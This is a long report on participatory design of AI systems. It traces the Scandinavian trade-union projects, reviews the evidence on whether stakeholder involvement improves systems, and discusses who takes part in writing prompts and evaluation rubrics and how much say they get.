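# Participatory design of AI systems: involving stakeholders in requirements, prompts and evaluation rubrics

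## What participatory design is and how it came to AI

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it, so that they influence decisions as well as supply information. It grew out of projects that researchers and trade unions ran in Norway, Sweden and Denmark in the 1970s, when computers were arriving in factories. Designers have since used it in hospitals, schools and government offices. Participatory AI applies the same practice to AI systems, including their data, their models, the instructions that steer them and the tests they have to pass.

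In this report, a stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, feels its effects or is responsible for it. A domain expert is a participant whom the team chose for their professional or lived knowledge of the subject, not for knowledge of AI. A requirement is a statement of what a system must or must not do. *User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) uses "participation" for any involvement of users in development work and "influence" for the power to make design decisions, so a person can participate for months without having any influence.

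Suppose a hospital wants a program that drafts discharge letters, and asks its nurses to help. Participatory design would let a nurse help decide what a letter must contain, what it must never say, and perhaps whether the hospital should have the program at all. Three more familiar roles leave those decisions to other people. In user testing, a designer watches her work with a version of the program, notes where she gets stuck and then decides what to change. In data labelling, she marks a thousand old letters as acceptable or unacceptable, following guidelines that somebody else wrote. Once the program is running, she may have to approve each draft before it goes out, which lets her stop a bad letter but not change what counts as a good one. Many people call this last role a human in the loop, though the term covers any arrangement in which human judgement enters a system's development or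 operation at set points.

The borders are not sharp. Labelling comes close to participatory design if the labellers also help write the guidelines, and so does a test session if the nurses have a say in what happens next. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual learning as one of the tradition's core principles, in which designers learn how people work now and those people learn what the technology could do.

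### The union projects

In *How many basic choices do we really make?*, the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard traces the first project to his unease about Simula, a programming language he had helped create. Companies were using it to plan production, and the plans tended to make their employees' jobs worse. In 1967 he proposed to the unions that they build up their own knowledge of computing. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union (NJMF) decided to apply for state research money, and the project ran from 1971 to 1973. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) calls it the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without the employers taking part, although the employers agreed to give the researchers access to their planning systems at four company sites.

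The project began with a conventional plan in which two researchers would study the systems, interview union members about what they wanted and turn the answers into guidelines. Over the summer of 1971, Nygaard came to think that this would produce some reports and two well-informed researchers, but nothing a local union could act on. The interviews also looked weak, since the members had had no chance to learn about the systems beforehand. So the team asked its steering committee to redefine the project's results as the actions unions took because of it, rather than the reports, and the committee voted unanimously in favor.

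From then on the local unions chose the topics and the researchers worked as their consultants. About 30 members took part at each site, in groups of six to eight, much like the study circles of Nordic adult education. According to Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, the groups met at least twice a week for two or three hours, did homework in between, and always began with a practical problem that every worker knew. One local union studied its company's production control system in detail and changed it in several important ways.

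The lasting result was a set of rules, beginning with the first local "data agreement" in 1973 or early 1974 (accounts differ). In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a central agreement. It required managers to tell employees about planned computer systems before putting decisions into effect, in language that non-specialists could follow, and gave employee representatives access to the documentation. Workers could also elect data shop stewards, union representatives who specialised in computing. Nygaard later put their number at about 2,000.

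Sweden's DEMOS project (1975–79) followed the same pattern, with support from the national trade union confederation. Its researchers worked with local unions at a newspaper, a locomotive repair shop, a metal factory and a department store. *Planning and control from the perspective of labour* (Carlsson, Ehn and colleagues, 1978) describes the project as both a study of how companies planned and used computers and a test of how a union could run such an investigation itself.

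Ehn, who worked on DEMOS, describes what happened at the repair shop in Örebro. In 1974 the state railways told the union there that a planning system called ISA-KLAR was coming. It would issue work orders in minute steps: get tools A and B, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove the cotter pin. Management set up project groups with at least one union representative in each. After two years the union was unhappy with how little it knew and could change, and in March 1976 it formed its own 14-person investigation group and called in the DEMOS researchers. At first it wanted them only to check the system's timings. In discussion, the union and the researchers came to see a bigger problem, which was that a system like this could take the skill out of the job. The group then spent more than a year studying production planning as a whole, and concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until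 the union had an agreement on its design and use.

Management officially accepted this. It appointed two planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician, but in practice the repair workers did the design. They proposed that everyone should learn the whole repair cycle and that teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist reviewed the proposals and made only minor adjustments. The union had gained almost nothing from its seats in the earlier project groups, because the basic question of how the shop should plan its work never got onto the agenda. Ehn concludes that a union has to build up knowledge in a process of its own, parallel to management's, before representation in management's project groups is worth much.

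The researchers did no follow-up study, so it is hard to say how far DEMOS improved things at Örebro in the long run. A 1988 report on the state railways, which Ehn quotes, credits the union's work and the collective agreement, but also a dialogue with a new managing director who happened to share much of the union's view. The law also helped by requiring Swedish employers, from January 1977, to negotiate with the local union before any major change in production, although employers could still make the final decision if the talks failed.

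By then the researchers had also found that a union could negotiate over how to introduce a machine, but that the machines on the market left it little room. UTOPIA, which began in 1981 with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, therefore set out to design new software for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) puts the number of participants at about fifteen. *Co-operative Design*, a first-hand account by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, says five of them were union members. Lundin, a historian, doubts that the project could have happened without its unusual backers. Government agencies paid for most of it, and a state-owned computer supplier and a Social Democratic newspaper cooperated.

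The researchers first tried to communicate with the graphic workers using system designers' usual data-flow diagrams, but failed. From 1982, they used mock-ups instead (Göransdotter, 2024). They used a cardboard box as a laser printer, a piece of wood as a mouse, sheets of paper as menus, and a slide projector to show the screens. The workers did page make-up with these as though the real machines existed, which let them show what they knew without having to put it into words. Later projects developed this into cooperative prototyping, in which users and designers try out and revise early versions of the software together.

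The software never became a product. UTOPIA's specification went into a system called TIPS, which several newspapers tested, but the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company that mainly wanted the image processing. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that nobody ever used the system, whereas Bødker and colleagues describe a pilot of the image part in real production at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The two accounts are consistent if a pilot does not count as use.

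The project's documents spread more widely than its program did. Lundin reports that unions used the 1983 requirement specifications in collective bargaining and that all of the roughly 50,000 union members received the final newsletter. Lundin also cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But Sweden already had stronger unions and different laws, so the comparison is weak evidence of UTOPIA's effect.

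### Democracy and better-fitting systems

Bjerknes and Bratteteig repeat three reasons for involving users that were already standard in 1977. Users' knowledge helps make systems that fit the work. People who took part have realistic expectations and resist the change less. Members of an organisation also have a right to a say in decisions that are likely to affect their work. Any manager can share the first two reasons, which are practical, but the third is a political claim that holds even where the software would have been just as good without users' involvement.

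Ehn wants participation both to improve the product and to change who has control, because workers and unions would have every reason to distrust participation that did only the first. In practice, people often pursued one aim without the other. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), large American corporations took up participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s to raise quality and save time and money. These goals did not require participants to benefit. The Scandinavians shifted as well. Bødker and colleagues write that they themselves had become designers more than politicians.

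UTOPIA, a union project, did not make work more democratic for everyone. In the newspaper trade, women worked as perforator typists, retyping journalists' typewritten text. One of the project's own reports discussed how these typists might take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig find little sign of this in the work agreements that the project approved. Göransdotter argues that software for expert users protected the skilled trade partly by keeping unskilled workers out of it.

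At a 1992 conference, Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler charged that this whole line of work had little or no effect on society. That seems too harsh for the early projects, given the Norwegian agreement and its data shop stewards. The charge is harder to dismiss for the later workshops and prototypes, which seldom had any effect outside the sessions themselves. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, argue that the metalworkers' project succeeded because it combined local action with a national strategy, and that design techniques need such support from outside the design process.

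American city planners had met the same difficulty earlier. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on urban programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". The ladder ranks participation by how much power citizens hold, with eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation, in which people give views but others decide, is the fourth rung from the bottom, and Arnstein classed it as tokenism. She wrote, in a line that Birhane and colleagues quote, that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless." Critics of AI projects now use the term "participation washing" when an organisation uses the appearance of participation to legitimise decisions that the participants could not change.

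### From machine learning to language models

AI research largely missed the waves of participation that reached personal computing and other software. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, then created a large demand for workers who had no say in the systems they helped build. Birhane and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million images for training and testing image recognition. Its makers used Amazon's crowdwork platform to hire more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries, but only to label data by filtering and checking the images. Publications often fail to mention such workers, and the usual protections for research participants often do not cover them.

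Interest in participation itself grew around 2018 to 2020. By then machine learning had spread into criminal justice, health care and hiring, and researchers had documented harm in all three. Researchers, regulators and others began calling for affected people to be involved, as a way to address problems that adjusting an algorithm did not fix. Some projects convened citizens' juries. Others involved people in formulating the problem before anyone built a model, or built the algorithm with them, as one project did for a service that transports donated food. Birhane and colleagues find the old division of aims in this work, between projects that use participation to refine a system and projects that aim to help communities gain power over the technology. They also find no agreed minimum standard for calling a project participatory.

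Language models, the systems behind chatbots, changed the point at which outsiders can take part in design. Most applications now adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a company has already trained. By the time a hospital or school starts work, the biggest decisions have been made, and Elmqvist and colleagues observe that most participatory efforts in AI come after such decisions. Outsiders can still help adapt the model, and much of that work is writing in ordinary language.

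A prompt is a set of written instructions that steers a language model. For the discharge letters, it might include instructions to put changed medicines first, to write for a reader with no medical training, and never to state a dose that is missing from the patient's record. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring the outputs, often written as yes-or-no questions such as "Does the letter name every medicine that changed?" and "Does it tell the patient whom to call?" Nurses can score fifty letters by hand, but for fifty thousand the hospital would probably use an LLM judge, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. If the outputs are pictures, the judge is a model that can read images.

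Before prompting, a nurse who disliked the drafts had to persuade an engineer to change the code or to gather new examples and retrain the model, so someone else had to interpret her objection. Now she can add a sentence to the prompt in her own words and see within seconds whether the new draft is better. UTOPIA's graphic workers did something similar with their cardboard machines, but the nurse is changing the working system. Her rubric criteria can matter even more than her prompt, because teams use the scores to choose between versions of the system.

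This access has limits. A language model follows a prompt less strictly than a computer executes code, and the same input can yield different outputs. Elmqvist and colleagues warn that steering a system indirectly, through examples and context, makes its results harder to predict and contest. An LLM judge may apply a criterion in a way its author never intended. The people who run the system can also remove the nurse's sentence from the prompt. Unless the hospital has made a firmer commitment, she is still only being consulted, which is the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder.

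## Deciding whether to involve stakeholders: does it produce better systems?

Before the hospital asks any nurses to help with its discharge letters, it has to decide whether involving them is worth the effort. People in favour usually say that participation works, which can mean at least four things. The drafts might contain fewer mistakes or take less time to check. More staff might use the program. Patients with little English might get letters as good as everyone else's. Or staff and patients might accept the hospital's decision as legitimate, even those who would have decided differently.

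### What "works" can mean

A project can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. For example, surgical nurses could tune the prompt until the surgical letters were excellent and everyone on their wards used the program, while the letters for psychiatric patients got worse. UTOPIA never led to a commercial product, but unions used its specifications in bargaining.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm proposed how to divide goods among the members of a group. People did not think the algorithm fairer when its rules were explained, but they did when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and overrule it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that people value being heard, but they allow that the groups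 may instead have approved of the algorithm's division because they realised it was already the best one. On either reading, participation changed people's opinions but left most of the results alone, so it would have done very little for a hospital that wanted more accurate letters.

Legitimacy is also hard to measure, because people tend to approve of a process that gave them what they wanted. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared several ways of taking part in AI-supported group decisions. Participants gave interviews, voted or did both, and the method made a good deal of difference to how heard they felt. Some were uneasy because they could not tell whether anyone had seen the avatar that represented them. One wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass" when a proposal failed. Another admitted that they were happy with the process when a proposal passed but doubted its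 legitimacy when one failed. If researchers survey that participant only after a favorable result, they will overestimate the participant's acceptance of the process.

Software researchers have mostly studied the more practical kinds of success. *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* (Abelein and Paech, 2013) lists the usual measures: user satisfaction, ease of use, system use, system and data quality, and whether the project kept to its time and budget. These don't cover fairness or legitimacy, so the large body of research on ordinary software offers evidence on whether participation produces better and more popular programs, but hardly any on those two questions.

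### The record from ordinary software

Blake Ives and Margrethe Olson argued in 1984, as Butler and Fitzgerald recount, that neither theory nor data supported the belief that successful systems need user involvement. They called this belief "almost an axiom" of their field. Only 36% of the 22 studies they reviewed had found a positive effect. In Cavaye's 1995 review of 19 newer studies, the share was 37%.

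Later reviews are more favourable. Bano and Zowghi (2015), in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, reviewed 87 empirical studies from 1980 to 2012. Their abstract lists 52 studies that found a positive contribution, 12 that found a negative one and 23 that were uncertain. Their earlier conference paper, *User involvement in software development and system success*, classified the same number of studies as 59, 7 and 21, and the body of the 2015 review's accepted manuscript still gives those older figures. The positive share is therefore either 60% or 68%, and a fair number of studies are evidently hard to classify. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development*, a review of 28 studies, also concluded that involvement matters to success.

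Counting studies in this way gives a small survey the same weight as a large experiment, and it cannot show how big the benefit is. A meta-analysis estimates the size of the benefit by combining the numerical results of many studies into an average effect. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, did this for 82 studies and judged participation to be "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation affected users' attitudes and behavior toward a system more than it affected productivity. Research on workplace participation in general shows a similar effect on attitudes but a larger one on productivity. He and King conclude that participation alone may not be enough to improve results significantly. They also suspect that much of the effect on attitudes may be due to academics and consultants having recommended participation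 for years.

Results vary a lot around the average. McKeen and Guimaraes (1997), in *Successful Strategies for User Participation in Systems Development*, started from mixed findings on user satisfaction and looked for the situations in which particular kinds of participation help. One study that Bano and Zowghi reviewed found that deeper involvement did not increase satisfaction with transaction-processing systems, which record routine events such as orders and payments, or among lower-level users. In both cases, it was enough for analysts to ask users what they needed. Other researchers have proposed that the stage of the project, the amount of involvement, or how the team picks its users matters, but Bano and Zowghi found too little evidence to support any of these claims.

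#### A study with the opposite result

The best-known negative result comes from *Don't underestimate the problems of user centredness in software development projects* (Heinbokel, Sonnentag and colleagues, 1996). The researchers followed 29 commercial projects in Germany and German-speaking Switzerland and sorted them into three levels of participation. Eight projects had at least one user representative on the team. In eleven others, at least a third of the team dealt with users directly. The remaining ten had little contact with users. The researchers questioned team members at the start and again 6 to 12 months later, when they also asked how well the project had gone.

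At the start, participation had no significant relationship with any of the six measures. By the second round, more participation was associated with worse results on four of them. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, was −0.47 with overall success, −0.45 with the team's effectiveness, −0.44 with its flexibility when something unexpected happened and −0.40 with innovation. The correlations with keeping to time and budget and with how easily the software could change were also negative, but not statistically significant. A correlation of −0.47 is large for this kind of research, but it is based on only about 25 projects, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.1 to −0.7.

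The interviews suggest how participation might cause trouble. Users developed more ambitious ideas as they learned what was possible, and they raised them when the software was already hard to change. In one project, they asked late for an interface that let them manipulate objects on the screen, because they had just seen one in another program. In another, a representative demanded changes as the developers were about to start testing. Some users feared losing their jobs to the new system and had little interest in helping.

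However, nearly nine-tenths of the people in the study were developers or their managers, and nobody measured whether the finished software was usable. The late request for a new interface looks like a disruption to developers, but it may have been a very good idea for the people who had to use the program. Heinbokel and colleagues make the same point, suggesting a trade-off between smooth engineering and usability, and they do not recommend leaving users out.

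#### Why the correlations do not settle it

Neither the positive nor the negative results show that participation was the cause. A company with a competent manager and a generous budget is more likely to involve its users and more likely to end up with a good system. Success can also cause participation, if users come to meetings because the project is going well. People who care about a system from the start may both volunteer for it and like it better afterwards. Abelein and Paech distinguish participation, meaning what users do in a project, from involvement, meaning how important the system is to them personally, but many studies mix the two.

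Of the 87 studies Bano and Zowghi reviewed, 46 were surveys and only 11 were experiments. If a survey asks the same person how much they took part and how satisfied they are, a generally cheerful respondent will rate both highly. This could partly explain He and King's finding that attitudes benefit most from participation.

Heinbokel and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. They checked whether troubled projects had called in users for help, and found that most of the representatives had been there since the early phases. Project size did not explain the result either. But a company that expects an argument over a new system may put a user on the team from the first day, and the study did not measure such expectations. Projects with user representatives ran less smoothly, in the judgement of the people running them, but the study does not show how those same projects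 would have gone without the representatives.

### Few controlled comparisons in AI

Testing whether stakeholder involvement produces better systems requires building the same system with and without stakeholders and comparing the two. Very little AI research does this, and no trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared finished systems this way. Researchers have compared community-written rubrics with machine-written ones, but a rubric is only one component of a system.

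Most recent projects build a system with participants and evaluate only that system. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025) is a careful example. Researchers worked with mental health professionals on the prompt for a chatbot that helps people question their own unhelpful thoughts, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. Nineteen people then used it, and four professionals reviewed it. They found that it kept to the core principles of the therapy, held a natural conversation and asked good open-ended questions. The professionals' advice may explain these results, but a current language model might do most of this given only a textbook description of the technique. Finding out would require comparing the chatbot with a second one built without the professionals.

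Surveys of the field have the same gap. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) examines nine participatory projects, including one that reported more equitable results when its designers ran the system on historical data. That is better evidence than participants' satisfaction, but it does not show how an algorithm designed by engineers alone would have performed on the same data. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in which involving frontline users appeared to improve performance and uncover risks that developers had missed. It adds that many projects involve people in only one phase and leave experts to define the problem and run the system afterwards. A disappointing result from such a project would be weak evidence against more extensive participation.

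Randomised trials of AI assistants are feasible. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial that ran online through the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. The trial randomly assigned patients to either one of two structured assistants for preparing for a medical appointment or a chatbot with minimal instructions. Because it compared designs, it cannot isolate the effect of anyone's input into them. But a hospital could use the same method to compare a prompt that nurses had helped write with one written without them.

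Such a trial would need many teams, perhaps dozens, assigned at random. If only one team worked with nurses and one worked alone, the difference between their letters might only reflect which team was better. Nobody could afford that many teams when each had to program a whole system, but it is much more realistic when each only has to write a prompt. The scoring criteria should come from people who worked on neither version, because using the nurses' own rubric would give an advantage to the version they shaped.

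Language models may also have made late requests less disruptive than Heinbokel and colleagues describe. A late request may now require only a new line in the prompt, though the team still has to check that the new line has not made other outputs worse. Nobody seems to have measured whether participation disrupts AI projects less for this reason.

### The argument over principle

Even if such trials found no gain in accuracy or use, many advocates would still want participation because they consider it a right. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) call this an intrinsic goal, and call wanting a better-functioning system an instrumental goal. Few people openly oppose the intrinsic goal. According to Tech Policy Press' *The participatory turn*, organisations more often sideline participation, saying it would be too slow, complex or costly.

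The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), objects to the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from its development to its deployment. As Maas and Moreno Inglés set out his central argument, participation needs a justification because it takes money and time and can lead to less well-informed decisions. Democratic control is justified wherever an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI by itself meets none of these conditions, because a court that uses an algorithm could already coerce people before it had one, and the pervasive effects come from the social structures around the technology.

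Himmelreich has four further objections. Democratising AI would duplicate existing forms of governance. It would also use resources in a way that creates new injustices, since the worst-off people have the least time and money for meetings. The public can overlook moral problems or create new ones. And participation is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompted the demand for it. Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

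This discussion concerns only some of what people mean by democratising AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and wider control over its governance. Himmelreich's argument does not apply to a hospital that asks six nurses about discharge letters because they know what goes wrong in them, since the hospital is making no claim about democracy. It still needs evidence that the nurses' knowledge helps.

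#### Coercion and pervasive effects

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it and nobody in a modern society can opt out. This greatly widens the meaning of coercion. Nobody can opt out of electricity or container shipping either, and few people conclude that the public should help design them. Some would accept that conclusion; the political scientist Richard Sclove, for example, argued in 1995 for democratising technology in general. Others will think the argument proves too much. Maas and Moreno Inglés also concede that a single application, which is what a team usually has to decide about, may create no new coercion.

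Wielinga and Buijsman give a better counterexample about pervasive effects. Social media feeds and search engines shape what millions of people read, and neither could exist without algorithms, so it makes little sense to blame their effects entirely on society.

#### Whether existing government is enough

Wielinga and Buijsman also point to software that checks whether people comply with social security rules. Research on Dutch municipalities found that civil servants introduced such systems without any policy decision by elected politicians. People who depend on benefits cannot opt out of dealing with the office that pays them. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated if others can set the conditions of their actions without giving them a say in return.

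This is a strong reply to the claim that existing governance is sufficient. But Himmelreich's own remedy would fit the case quite well, since a city could require its elected council to approve every such system. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a system approved by the council could still oppress a minority that the council never heard. The disagreement is therefore about whether elected bodies protect the people whom a system harms most. The less someone trusts them to do so, the more reason that person has to support participatory design as a matter of right.

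#### Cost, and the risk of a hollow success

*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure and should do the same for high-impact AI, in proportion to the risk. Residents would decide on objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would choose the technical settings. The paper weighs the expense of consultation against the consequences of a harmful or illegitimate system, including lost trust and later repairs. That comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that participation makes harmful systems less likely, which the controlled studies have yet to show. Even a small reduction in risk could justify the expense where a failure would be disastrous, but probably not for a program that suggests meeting times.

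Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge the problem of unequal resources and suggest paying participants. They also accept that it is unfair to ask people to take part if they cannot do so effectively. An agency that serves people too ill to work should find some other way to represent them.

Wielinga and Buijsman's positive case for participation relies partly on research, much of it about courts, showing that people are more satisfied with an outcome when they think the process was fair, whether or not the outcome favoured them. The most important factors are having a chance to speak and seeing that decision-makers are willing to consider one's needs. The weakness of this argument is that an organisation could use the findings as a guide to participation washing. Wielinga and Buijsman try to prevent this by requiring decision-makers to give participants' views due weight. Maas and Moreno Inglés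 go further and want legal backing for participation, which they call "participation teeth", and the power to refuse a system altogether.

They also concede Himmelreich's point that more participation is not always better, and ask for representative groups instead of everybody. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but allows that democratisation may well have drawbacks. Himmelreich's case is convincing against a general demand to involve everyone in everything, but much weaker against involving stakeholders in a particular system that people cannot avoid and that no elected body has examined.

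### Questions to answer before starting

Maas and Moreno Inglés borrow a scheme from Delgado and colleagues (2023), who sort participatory projects by their purpose, the decisions on the table, the people involved and the methods. A team needs to settle the purpose and the decisions before it can sensibly choose people or methods. For the hospital, that would mean answering questions like these:

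- Which kind of success does it want, and what would count as failure? If it wants accuracy, it should collect test cases before the first meeting. If it wants legitimacy, it should plan to ask the people whose proposals lost.
- What do the nurses know that the developers do not? He and King advise designing participation around knowledge of the work if the aim is productivity, and around users' personal stake in the system if the aim is acceptance. The same meetings may not serve both.
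- Which decisions are still open, and is dropping the program one of them? If the hospital has already signed the contract and fixed the prompt, it should tell people so and not call the meeting participation.
- Can patients and staff avoid the system, and has anyone accountable to them examined it? If the answer to both is no, they have a claim to be heard even if the letters come out no better.
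- Can the people with the most at stake take part effectively, and without losing by it?
- What will the hospital compare the result with? It can keep the prompt from before the nurses' changes, run both versions on the same records and have people who do not know which is which score the letters. That would not separate the nurses' contribution from the effect of simply spending longer on the prompt, unless the developers also spent the same time revising a copy on their own.

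## Choosing who takes part and what they may decide

Once the hospital has decided to involve its nurses, it has to settle how much say to give them. That affects whom it should invite and what it should tell them. A nurse who fills in a survey about the layout of the letters needs ten minutes and no preparation. One who helps decide whether the hospital buys the program at all needs more time, information and some assurance that a "no" would count.

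### Four degrees of involvement

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compared nine traditions of participation, including Scandinavian participatory design, citizens' deliberation and the mathematical study of voting. It drew on them to build a scale with four degrees of participation, similar to Arnstein's ladder but simpler. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) later used the scale to sort 37 AI projects, including the four examples here.

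- *Consult.* People state their preferences and the designers decide what to do with them. The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash it could not avoid. Respondents had no say over the questions, let alone over any car. In the hospital, nurses might rank three layouts for the letters.
- *Include.* People discuss options that somebody else has drawn up. In workshops for the Model Card Authoring Toolkit, Wikipedia editors compared several versions of a machine-learning model, argued over the trade-offs and picked the ones that best fitted their community. Nurses might debate three prompts that the developers had written.
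- *Collaborate.* People create options together with the designers. In the project on transporting donated food, people from the groups involved each helped build a model of how they would share out the donations, and the designers combined these models into one algorithm. Nurses might write prompts alongside the developers, with the hospital choosing among the results.
- *Own.* People decide how the project runs as well as what it produces. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a self-organised community that works on machine translation for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries have taken part, moving freely between roles and voting on meeting agendas. In the hospital, a nurses' committee might control the project's budget and decide whether to have the program.

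Kim and colleagues list several projects under two or more of these degrees, presumably because different groups in the same project had different amounts of power. Delgado and colleagues apply the scale separately to a project's purpose, decisions, participants and methods. For example, a hospital might let a patients' association choose its own representatives but ask them only to fill in a survey.

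They want teams to specify in advance how much say people will get, instead of treating participation as something a project either has or lacks. They do not think every project should aim for ownership.

### How much say people usually get

Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system.

| What participants did or could decide | Projects (of 80) |
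|---|---|
| Helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Stated preferences or values, for example in interviews or surveys | 68 |
| Met the team more than once | 18 |
| Had a say in the model's type, inputs, goals or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Helped set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Discussed early on what their own role should be | 0 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

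In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose the participants. Project leaders therefore typically asked people for their views once, mostly about what they would see on the screen. A nurse in such a project might choose where the "rewrite this letter" button goes, but not which mistakes are most important for the program to avoid.

The last zero in the table partly results from how the researchers built their sample. They searched for papers about designing AI systems, so they would probably have missed a team that decided against using AI on its participants' advice. The papers may also leave out meetings that their authors thought too minor to report.

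Interviews with 12 of the authors suggest that many had wanted to do more. People in companies had to fit participation to management targets, and academics to semesters, grants and the pressure to publish. One industry researcher admitted, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours." Another interviewee's team started with the people it could easily contact and never reached the people the system was supposed to benefit. The participants might have described these projects differently, but they were not interviewed.

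#### Whether this has changed

For *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) searched computing publications from January 2019 to July 2025. From 202 articles, they selected 26 that dealt with participation, social justice and the design of AI systems. The most common arrangement, found in ten articles, was an exchange of information between researchers and participants. Five articles tried to set up or argued for a partnership with shared power. In four, researchers and community members worked more or less as equals. In one of these, researchers sat on the steering committee of a San Diego coalition concerned with the city's "smart" streetlights, and community members contributed directly to the research. The categories are rough, since two of these four articles are also among the ten.

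Eighteen of the articles place participation at the problem-definition stage, earlier than the interface work that Delgado and colleagues mostly found. But several are theoretical and describe what ought to happen, and Lupetti and colleagues conclude that participation committed to justice is still more an ambition than a reality. Their search selected authors with an unusually strong reason to share power. If even these authors seldom report doing so, practice elsewhere has probably not changed much. The two reviews used different methods, though, so they cannot establish a trend.

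Two other counts look more encouraging, though the second is selective. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviewed 59 studies that used scenarios to explore the future of computing. Consulting was the most common degree of involvement (21 studies), followed closely by collaborating (17). *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) compiled an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, of which 39 are community-led and only six are public consultations. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, a rule that would exclude many of the projects in the 2023 study.

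The atlas agrees with that study on one point. Participants had a role in formulating the problem in 85 projects, but in developing the model in only nine and in training it in 16. None of this is good evidence about prompts and rubrics, because it is much easier to involve outsiders in writing those than in developing or training a model.

### Recruiting people

Once the hospital has decided what is open to discussion, it needs to find participants. Kim and colleagues examined how the 37 projects in their study recruited participants, and interviewed five AI researchers about details that papers rarely report. They chose the projects for variety, so their numbers show a range of practice and don't represent the field as a whole.

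#### Identifying the groups

Twenty-four of the projects recruited people who would use the system's output, and 23 recruited people who would create data for it. Only 14 recruited people the system would make decisions about. If the hospital followed the same pattern, it would invite nurses and forget the patients, who have to understand the letters at home.

Leaving a group out can be reasonable. The developers of one tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients because they were hard to involve and only indirectly connected to the tool. That reasoning would not apply to discharge letters, since patients are their main readers. A simple precaution is to list everyone who writes, checks, receives or is responsible for a letter, including relatives and family doctors, and to record why any group was not invited. Some of the 37 projects published such reasons, which lets readers challenge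 them.

#### Reaching them

Researchers recruited participants in 24 projects, and participants initiated recruitment in five. The most common method, used in 22 projects, was to recruit through an organisation such as a charity, university or workers' group. Seventeen projects used social media, advertisements, mailing lists or similar channels, ten used personal contacts, and six recruited at events. Many combined several of these methods.

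All five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. Writing to strangers worked less well. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits and got no collaborations. Another interviewee, who works at a nonprofit, said that an unexpected offer of payment from an unfamiliar organisation can look like odd marketing research. That interviewee still approached strangers, because personal contacts tend to bring in people with the same interests. Interviewees suggested that a first message should show earlier projects, be clear about pay and explain what that particular group could contribute.

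Recruiting participants through an organisation introduces its own bias. If the hospital asks ward managers to suggest nurses, it may get the ones who rarely complain. If it asks a patients' charity, it may meet only the director, as a stand-in for patients. One interviewee preferred grassroots groups because they could bring their members directly into the work.

#### Removing barriers

Some projects met online or at flexible times so that more people could attend. Birhane and colleagues warn that an open invitation still tends to miss the worst-off people, who may read poorly, have no spare time or know no one who would pass the invitation on. To reach them, the hospital could hold a session in the patients' own language, or telephone people who will never fill in a web form. Legal and ethical approval can also be a barrier. One researcher whom Kim and colleagues interviewed left out a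 group because including it might have added years to the study. The researcher later regretted this, and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

Sometimes people sign up and do not come. Munarini (2025), in *When no one shows up (at first)*, describes three workshops on equity in AI hiring tools. One was for young people, roughly 18 to 35, who were not AI experts and belonged to a group that might face discrimination in hiring. A youth organisation helped publicise it, and ten people registered. At the starting time, one person was in the room. Munarini almost cancelled, but extended the welcome period instead. Over the next forty minutes three more people arrived, two of whom had not registered.

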